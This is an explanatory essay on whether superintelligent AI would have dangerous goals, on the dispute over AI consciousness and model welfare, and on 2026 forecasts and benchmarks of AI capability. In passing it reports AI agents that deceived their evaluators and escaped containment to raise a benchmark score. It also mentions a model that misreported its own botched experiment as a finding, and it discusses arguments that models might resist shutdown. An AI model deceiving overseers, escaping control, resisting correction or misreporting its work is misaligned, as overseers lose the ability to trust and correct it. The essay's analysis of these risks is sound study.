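According to Dennett, ascribing goals to a system is useful when we have reason to think it is well designed for some purpose and when predicting its behaviour from its physics or its design is impractical. Anyone may refuse to adopt this intentional stance towards a chess computer, he wrote, "and accept its checkmates". The usefulness of the stance does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

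In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. The argument about superintelligence depends only on his weaker claim from 1971. Dennett also applied the strategy to lightning and thermostats. A thermostat can do very little to achieve the one goal we ascribe to it, so we cannot tell whether something is dangerous just because we can describe it as having a goal.

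The method assumes good design, so it gives wrong predictions wherever a system has flaws. This matters for AI models because training may leave them with a jumble of habits that no single goal explains. If a model pursued one outcome in some situations and a conflicting one in others, calling either its goal would be misleading. But consciousness has no bearing on this problem, which concerns how consistently the model behaves.

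### Searle's objection that machines have no real motives

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in the *New York Review of Books* in 2014. Searle's Chinese room argument holds that someone could produce perfect answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that computers manipulate symbols in the same way and understand nothing.

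Searle applied this to superintelligence. If we fear that a malicious machine will destroy us, he argued, then "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and without consciousness it cannot be. He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but he thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to do so on their own, because they have no beliefs, desires or motivations. He also denied that Deep Blue had played chess against Kasparov, since it was not conscious of playing.

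Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger lies in what a machine does. Searle had asked who cares whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious, and such a computer can kill people. MIRI cites the trading algorithms of Knight Capital, which had no malice but made millions of unintended trades in 2012 because of faulty code, costing the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

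The mathematician Olle Häggström argued in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* that Searle's Chinese room argument, even if it succeeds, does not rule out such an uprising. Searle had admitted that a computer program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would need internal states that functioned as desires, which Häggström calls "z-desires" after the zombies of philosophy, which behave like people but feel nothing. If a person can come to want to wipe out humanity, the duplicate can come to z-want it, with the same consequences.

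His second example answers the part of Searle's objection about machines acting "on their own". Chess programs adjust their scoring formulas by playing many fast games against versions of themselves. A program might learn this way to give a high score to positions with two rooks on the c-file, and start moving its rooks there even though no programmer told it to. Its z-desire did not come from a conscious mind, at least not directly.

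These replies succeed because the argument about superintelligence does not require malice. Searle may be right that an unconscious machine cannot be malicious, and if so, nobody could reasonably blame or hate it. But to defend his conclusion, he would need to show that an unconscious machine could not behave dangerously, and his admission about duplicating behaviour makes that very hard.

### Pinker and LeCun on the drive to dominate

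Another objection is that machines could have goals but would not want power. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage reproduced in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that the goals come from somewhere else.

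Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, gave a fuller version in Scientific American with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct because those that lacked one left fewer descendants. In violent primates like our ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so we associate intelligence with dominance, but AI systems have no such history. The article cites female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for access to mates.

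Pinker and LeCun agree with Bostrom that intelligence does not determine a system's final goals. They disagree with him about instrumental goals, the things a system seeks because they help it achieve something else. Russell answered both men in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, arguing that a machine would not need to fear death to resist shutdown, since "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

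People also do a lot of harm without any urge to dominate. When farmers clear a forest where elephants live, they usually want the land and have no interest in ruling the elephants. MIRI compares a dangerous AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction simply by being better at taking limited resources.

Russell goes too far when he writes that machines will acquire such subgoals whatever objective we build in. Gallow's examples showed that some goals give a system little reason to seek power. A system might also be unable to gain it, or have a stronger reason to leave the off switch alone. But LeCun's reassurance has a larger gap. He assumed that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", such as Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans. Present training methods do not let developers reliably set a model's goals.

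Evolution could still matter if AI systems copied themselves with small variations, because the versions best at spreading would become more common whatever their developers intended. A recent paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* warned about such "evolvable AI". In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes the warning and argues that AI wants "nothing much". For now, companies mostly decide which models survive, so selection is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild, but that would change if systems began to spread without permission.

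### How consciousness could raise or lower the risk

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions. He takes intelligence to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system could have much of one and little or none of the other. He argues that, to a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence and does not depend on consciousness.

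VanRullen imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious but leaves its abilities unchanged. Because he places current systems low on both dimensions, he expects the result to be a conscious entity about as intelligent as a mouse, or possibly a parrot. The comparison is odd for systems whose agents recently broke into Hugging Face, but the thought experiment does not depend on it. Making a much more capable AI conscious would not give it new means of causing harm either. VanRullen quotes a similar example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. If you read a program's code and find that running it will destroy the human race, learning that the code will also produce consciousness does not change your prediction.

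VanRullen allows that consciousness could affect the risk indirectly, and he describes several ways this could happen.

Consciousness could lower the risk through empathy. If sharing another being's feelings requires having feelings, a conscious AI might be more reluctant to hurt people. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has called computers without this capacity "sociopaths", and at least two companies aim to promote artificial consciousness partly for safety. VanRullen considers the idea only conceivable, since empathy may also require a human-like body or an understanding of other minds. He also gives the counterexample that people built nuclear weapons despite being conscious.

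Consciousness could raise the risk if it is necessary for advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking. VanRullen calls this hypothesis "conscious supremacy". If it is true, companies that only enlarge unconscious models will eventually stop making progress, and as they compete to reach superintelligence they will turn to building conscious ones, perhaps without realising it. Conscious systems would then be the dangerous ones, but only because unconscious systems could not become intelligent enough.

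Mistakes about consciousness could cause trouble too. People who wrongly believe that a chatbot is conscious might harm themselves or others to protect its supposed interests. People who mistake a conscious AI for a mere tool might mistreat it and give an otherwise harmless system a reason to turn against them. The remedies conflict, because one is to persuade people that AI has no feelings and the other is to persuade them that it does. VanRullen thinks nobody can yet determine which systems are conscious. He doubts that current language models are, because their words lack the connections to taste, smell and memory that give a word like "chocolate" its meaning for us, but he acknowledges that this view rests on unproven assumptions.

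Sentience would matter to the whole argument only if superhuman planning required consciousness and digital computers could never be conscious, because then nobody could build a superintelligence on them. Some theories of consciousness do deny that conventional computers could be conscious, but the claim that superhuman planning requires consciousness is much harder to defend. Each time a machine masters something that people do consciously, either the machine is conscious or the task did not require consciousness. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the view that consciousness is not required for playing chess or for predicting short-term share prices, which the stock market does better than people do.

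MIRI accepts that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan and to understand other minds as well as we do. Learning that an AI was conscious would change what we owed it, but not necessarily what it was likely to do. Similarly, learning that bears are conscious would give us more reason to treat them well but might not change the safety advice for hikers.

### Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic

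A current dispute concerns what developers should teach models about their own consciousness. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a document it uses in training that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The company wrote that it was not sure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally), but that the issue was "live enough to warrant caution". In February it interviewed Claude Opus 3, a model it was retiring, about its preferences, and gave the model a blog after it asked to keep publishing its reflections.

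Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, considers this a serious mistake. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he flatly denies that AI systems are conscious and argues that consciousness probably arises only in living things. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, arguing that Claude's stated uncertainty about its moral status is no evidence of an inner life because Anthropic trains it on text that expresses the same uncertainty.

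Suleyman separately argues that a model that has learned it may deserve welfare and rights could act as though it were entitled to them, and might resist people who try to restrict it. Speaking of Claude, he said in an interview that this would make it "a lot harder to turn it off or to control it" (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*). He wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from training documents, though he credits Anthropic with good faith. His company competes with Anthropic, as eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation 'Dangerous'* points out.

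In October, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, a rule that covers only extreme cases. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that Suleyman has since called efforts to protect model welfare "completely misguided". He replied "Not while I'm around" when asked whether Microsoft would adopt a similar approach.

Suleyman's argument about control does not depend on his view that machines cannot be conscious. Training could teach an unconscious model to behave as if it had rights, just as self-play teaches a chess program to put its rooks on the c-file. His point about circularity is also sound, but it applies equally to a company that trains its model to deny having feelings, since those denials would be no better as evidence than trained claims to have them.

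It is less clear that Anthropic's approach makes Claude harder to control. Suleyman cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face and asks readers to imagine that they had also believed people were violating their rights. But by his own account, they deceived and escaped in pursuit of a benchmark score, so removing talk of welfare from training would not have removed the danger. Researchers could test whether such talk adds to the danger by training two models that differ only in whether their training documents discuss the model's welfare, and comparing how often each resists correction or shutdown.

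## Four views of when superintelligence will arrive

People who have studied the same evidence disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive. Some expect it within a few years, and others think it likely but probably further off. A third group expects AI to spread slowly through society, as electricity did, and finds the usual idea of superintelligence confused. A fourth believes that present methods cannot produce it. Many people combine parts of several views, and many have changed their minds during 2026.

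### Within a few years

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts sharply forward. In the update, Lifland and colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that companies do not deliberately slow down by a substantial amount, though the forecasters want them to. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

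The reasoning behind such dates is a modern version of Good's. AI companies already use AI for much of the work of building better AI. Kokotajlo expects that once AI can do all of it, progress will accelerate, probably by a lot, and the remaining weaknesses of AI systems will disappear quickly. One of those weaknesses is that AI systems need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing.

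The biggest reason for the new dates was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. When the AI Futures Project built that model in December 2025, it pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by about three to five years, largely because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

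Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a SAR in six ways:

| Method | How it works | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends the exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI does, and how independently | Late 2027 |
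| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

Two of the methods produce two dates each. The research taste date depends on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. The date from uplift per ECI point is December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson's model puts superintelligence itself about a year away, and Lifland and colleagues infer that a SAR would have to come first.

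The AI Futures Model simulates many possible histories of AI, each with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how much progress speeds up when research judgement improves. For the filtered model, the forecasters kept only the histories in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of these, a SAR arrived by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in most of the histories that passed the first filter.

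This is the least convincing of the six methods, because it relies on the rarest histories in a model that had just failed for reasons Lifland and colleagues could not establish. The simple extrapolations are more convincing. Three of them leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But the six results are less independent than they look, because they draw heavily on evidence from one company, including employees' impressions of their own productivity.

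The labour method shows how much those impressions matter. In August, Lifland and colleagues had introduced the basic technique to forecast when coding would be automated. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. Suppose engineers now work 3 times as fast with AI, and an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The remainder has to grow from 2 to 19, which takes about three and a quarter doublings. At six months per doubling, the automated coder arrives in a little over a year and a half.

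In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli doubts the starting figures. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became less comfortable with them. Anthropic's staff reported their uplift by choosing emoji in informal polls, and the figure reached 12 in October. OpenAI instead asked its researchers how much they would give up to use its best AI rather than the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. Tadepalli calculates that this implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast.

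The comparison is somewhat unfair because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the answers exclude whatever help it gave. Still, the gap between 12 and 1.3 is large enough that anyone extrapolating from self-reports should worry about how the question was asked. Tadepalli also notes that METR measured only AI research. Its findings cannot show how quickly a SAR would lead to a TED-AI, which is the step people with longer timelines usually dispute.

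Paul Christiano is less confident about the date but almost as alarmed. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent training models on human feedback, later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he spoke as a private citizen and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. That is a harder milestone than a TED-AI, which only has to match the top experts, so his estimate is not far from the AI Futures Project's range.

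Christiano put the risk of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought it would be well above 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that significantly slowed them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summarises Christiano's position as a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can. That figure has no one-year limit, which is probably why it is so much higher.

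Christiano's argument for acting now is mostly about security. A company might notice halfway through an intelligence explosion that its systems were becoming dangerous and decide to hold them back. But its security is too weak to stop someone from stealing those systems or the techniques for making them, and a thief would not have to wait. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He also thinks no single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution during the explosion.

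These forecasts are unusually easy to test because their dates are close. If Anthropic's progress fell back to its historical rate, nearly every method in the table would lose its basis. An end to acceleration alone would not have that effect, since the research taste method already assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

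### Likely, but probably later

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who previously helped run Epoch AI, accepts much of this argument but is more doubtful than Kokotajlo about a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that needs no extra computers. Erdil called this their main difference when the two debated in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November.

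Such an explosion would begin with a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data from the outside world. Better AI would find ways to get more out of both, which would produce still better AI. This loop would have to continue through many successive tenfold improvements before it stalled. A company might then make ten years of progress in about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident in this, and he put the chance of it happening over the next three years at 10–20%. He put Kokotajlo's estimate at over 50%.

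Patel's written summary gives Erdil's figure as about 20% before 2029, which applies the top of Erdil's own range to a shorter period. It gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. In 2025, Erdil had told Patel that AI would be able to do all remote work around 2045. These dates do not refer to quite the same event as an intelligence explosion, because AI could outperform every expert years before it took over all the work in the economy.

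Kokotajlo's position in the conversation was also milder than some summaries suggest. He thinks that without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control and misaligned AI systems will be in charge in a couple of years. He said this to correct Patel, who had introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He called full automation of AI research in 2027 only slightly more likely than not, and said it might come in 2028 or 2029.

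Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. They thought that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either was high enough to require a serious plan. This makes sense, since homeowners insure against fire at odds far below 10%. They also agreed that it is a mistake to antagonise China if a global treaty may be needed to make superintelligence go well. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people if they vastly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.

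The philosopher Toby Ord gives similar dates. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He also said that an extraordinarily intelligent system created inside a data centre might lack the skills to transform the economy straight away. Since nobody knows the date, he wants governments to prepare for an early arrival while also building institutions and negotiating treaties that could take many years. He warned people against using the uncertainty to choose whichever timeline suits them.

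Sudden transformations are rare, which is a general reason to prefer later dates. Williams argues that the short-timeline forecasts describe the largest and fastest change in human history, so they require very strong evidence. This is a good reason to start with a low probability of early arrival, but we still have to judge how much the evidence of the past year should raise that probability. Williams himself thinks none of the reasons for scepticism is conclusive.

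Small differences in assumptions also produce large differences in dates. In the uplift example above, a doubling time of ten months instead of six would delay the automated coder by more than a year, and no one can measure the doubling time that precisely from a few noisy observations. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. He worries both about people who assume they have many years and about people who now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

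Erdil would have reason to move closer to Kokotajlo's view if AI kept improving rapidly at a company whose computing power and outside data had stopped growing. Nobody has tested this cleanly because companies are adding computers so quickly. Erdil already makes ambitious predictions for 2027, when he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

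### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked together at Princeton University, think that forecasters pay too much attention to what AI can do in the laboratory. They set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet, and Narayanan compares the likely importance of AI to that of the industrial revolution. They argue that AI is a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, whereas talk of superintelligence treats it almost as a separate species.

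Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. People and organisations then have to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Developers might need only months to train a model that reads medical scans, but somebody still has to build a product that fits a hospital's records system, test it on patients and satisfy regulators. The hospital then has to decide who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. Faster invention does little to shorten these later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation of the economy to take decades.

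Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They object that nobody can define intelligence well enough to measure it on a single scale, as people do when they picture AI soon moving far beyond mice, chimpanzees and humans. They argue that we should care instead about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are far more powerful than their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, although their brains are much the same, because they have better tools, and AI adds to those tools. In some activities, AI may also have little room to improve on people, because chance limits how well anyone can do. The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

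The objection that intelligence has no single scale counts against picturing it as a line, but not against Bostrom's definition, which a system could meet even if nobody could combine its abilities into one number. The claim that some abilities have limited room for improvement is more serious. If it is right, a system could be vastly better than people at proving theorems but only slightly better at persuading them, which would make it harder for the system to take power.

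Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary methods of control to be enough, such as restricting an AI system's permissions, monitoring it, auditing its work and requiring a person's approval for important actions. They predict that supervising AI will become a growing part of most people's jobs. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They think drastic measures intended to stop superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

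*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reduces the theory to the claim that a long causal chain connects a more capable model to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be true even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A better-designed AI might invent a drug in an afternoon, for example, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients got well. They say that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 is no reason to accept their theory, and by the same logic, an impressive new model should not count against it.

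Narayanan has since applied the theory to AI research itself. In September 2026 he commented on Anthropic's chart of automation levels, the kind of evidence from which the AI Futures Project derives a SAR in late 2027. Narayanan thinks it does not imply that an intelligence explosion is anywhere close. He separates several things that people often run together:

- People can delegate a task to AI without the AI doing the whole task alone.
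- AI can do every separate task in a process while people still run the process.
- A fully automated process might not produce faster progress.
- Faster progress might not lead to AI that keeps improving itself, and even that might not lead to an explosion.

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would grow enormously and companies would no longer need engineers. AI has since come to write nearly all the code at many companies. According to Narayanan, they release software moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects the same pattern in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks. In Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation was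 still at 0%.

Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people many chances to notice mistakes and keep control. He accepts that this could change if AI ran the whole cycle of improving AI without people. He would rather see governments regulate that closed loop than limit computing power or try to define superintelligence in law. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the text of a July talk, he said the theory holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. But he does not think any achievement in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

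The theory is strongest on how fast the economy will change and weaker on what could happen inside an AI company. Such a company can use its new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator, so the later stages put few limits on AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that people experience the risks of AI when somebody deploys it, not when somebody develops it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Another system could become dangerous during testing while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy the previous version.

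Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" AI sceptics, although Narayanan says he is not a sceptic about AI. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the group but thinks their best arguments are about speed and scale. In his view, these arguments are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, a more uneven superintelligence and a more gradual transformation, but they do not show that AI is heading for a different outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, since they describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and decline to predict what comes after it.

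### Present methods will not be enough

The best-known versions of this view date from 2022. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that neural networks needed to be combined with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI research. Yann LeCun argued in a position paper that larger language models would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and proposed building machines around a learned model of how the world works.

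Their strongest argument is that present-day models learn much less efficiently than people. A model needs vastly more text and practice than any person could get through, while a new employee can learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of conversation, mistakes and advice. If learning from so little requires a different kind of system, adding more data and computing power to the present kind could bring steady improvement for years without producing a superintelligence. The date would depend on when somebody had the missing idea, and nobody can predict that by extrapolating a trend.

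The forecast that AI progress would soon hit a wall has done badly. In 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems. Marcus could fairly point out that proof-checking programs run on symbols and rules, so some of these results do combine neural networks with symbolic methods, as he wanted. But developers achieved them by training neural networks further rather than replacing them. Williams now considers confident predictions of a wall a sign of irresponsible scepticism.

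The argument about learning has held up better, and some people who accept it still expect superintelligence soon. Patel argued for about a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot replace his video editor. Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

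Patel changed his forecast because he thinks a narrow system could excel at AI research. GPT-6 is narrow, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. He imagines a successor that is unusually good at AI research and makes as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He thinks such a system could lead, within about a year, to others that learn as flexibly as people do. A human researcher would not need to find the missing idea, because AI could.

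This weakens the inference from "present methods are not enough" to "superintelligence is far away". To defend a late date, a sceptic would also have to show that present AI cannot discover better methods. A sceptic could still question Patel's comparison, because companies have spent much of the time since GPT-3 came out in 2020 building bigger data centres as well as developing better ideas. Even a brilliant automated researcher could not build six years' worth of data centres in one year.

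Patel suggested testing how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam does not address learning speed, since a system could beat them all after millions of practice rounds and still learn far more slowly than a child. Patel also suggested testing whether an AI trained only on writings up to 1700 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If a system passed either test, it would be hard to argue that it lacked some basic human ability to learn. The case for a missing idea would grow stronger if models kept setting records in mathematics and programming but made little headway on unfamiliar games and jobs.

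### The four views compared

| View | Date | Main reason | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a few years | A SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028 (AI Futures Project); about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year (Christiano) | AI already speeds up AI research, and better AI should speed it up more | Whether progress stays well above its historical rate and a SAR exists by the end of 2028 |
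| Likely, but probably later | A 10–20% chance of a software-only explosion within three years and a median of 2040 for full automation (Erdil); a median of 2038 for transformative AI (Ord) | There is little evidence that AI can keep improving itself for long without more computers and data | Whether rapid improvement continues when computing power and outside data stop growing |
| Normal technology | Decades for the main effects on society; no date for superintelligence | Many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems | Whether AI can run the whole cycle of AI research without people, and whether sudden economic change follows |
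| Present methods will not be enough | No date, because it depends on a new idea | Present systems learn too slowly from experience | Whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game or job as quickly as a person |

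## How far present systems are from superintelligence

The best AI systems of late 2026 have solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve for more than a century, but they cannot yet do the everyday work of a small research organisation as well as its staff. A system that was far better than humans at mathematics but mediocre at other tasks would not be superintelligent, so measuring the gap requires assessing each ability separately.

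### Where AI matches or passes top experts

Mathematics is the clearest case. Apart from the Riemann hypothesis, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Such an effort is more like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, confined to one subject, than like a single brilliant mathematician.

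Benchmark scores have risen steeply. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish strong models.

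OpenAI also reported 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC-AGI-3 result is only partial evidence against the argument that AI learns too slowly from experience. Patel had suggested testing models on games they had never seen, but the test's games are far simpler than commercial ones, and developers can train models on similar puzzles.

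Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tried Astra on practical programming work before the model's release and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Most of these results came from verifiable tasks, the kind developers use for most reinforcement learning. Training a model to choose good research questions is harder, because it may take years to become clear whether a choice was good, and experts may never agree.

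### Where AI falls short

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In November, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives more detail about an October round. Epoch graded each piece of work against a list of requirements it would expect a human employee to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% does not mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

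Some of the failures would worry an employer. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a graphic too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis.

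The test somewhat understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that AI has mastered, even a rapidly improving model could keep failing those that remain. The test also measures what a model can do alone, but many employees produce acceptable work only after a colleague comments on a draft.

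METR found a similar weakness in judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new results on abilities that matter for AI research. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

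Models are improving even at designing tests. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the best a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can reach that bar without being good enough for METR's researchers to want to use it. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because there is no answer sheet and each result depends on expert opinion.

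Models also often guess when they do not know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. If it got 60 out of 100 questions right, it would give a wrong answer to about 24 of the other 40 and admit ignorance on 16. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so present methods do not make this weakness inevitable.

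Present systems also have difficulty controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes. That would be a poor score for a healthy adult, but physical skill is only loosely related to superintelligence, which concerns cognitive tasks. Using a computer through its screen is more relevant because much office work depends on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

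### How METR measures a time horizon

Results from so many different tests are hard to compare, and many people have turned instead to the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as a way to express what AI can do in units of human work. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. The suite it used in spring 2026 has 228 of them, and the longest take a person no more than about 30 hours.
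2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate instead.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

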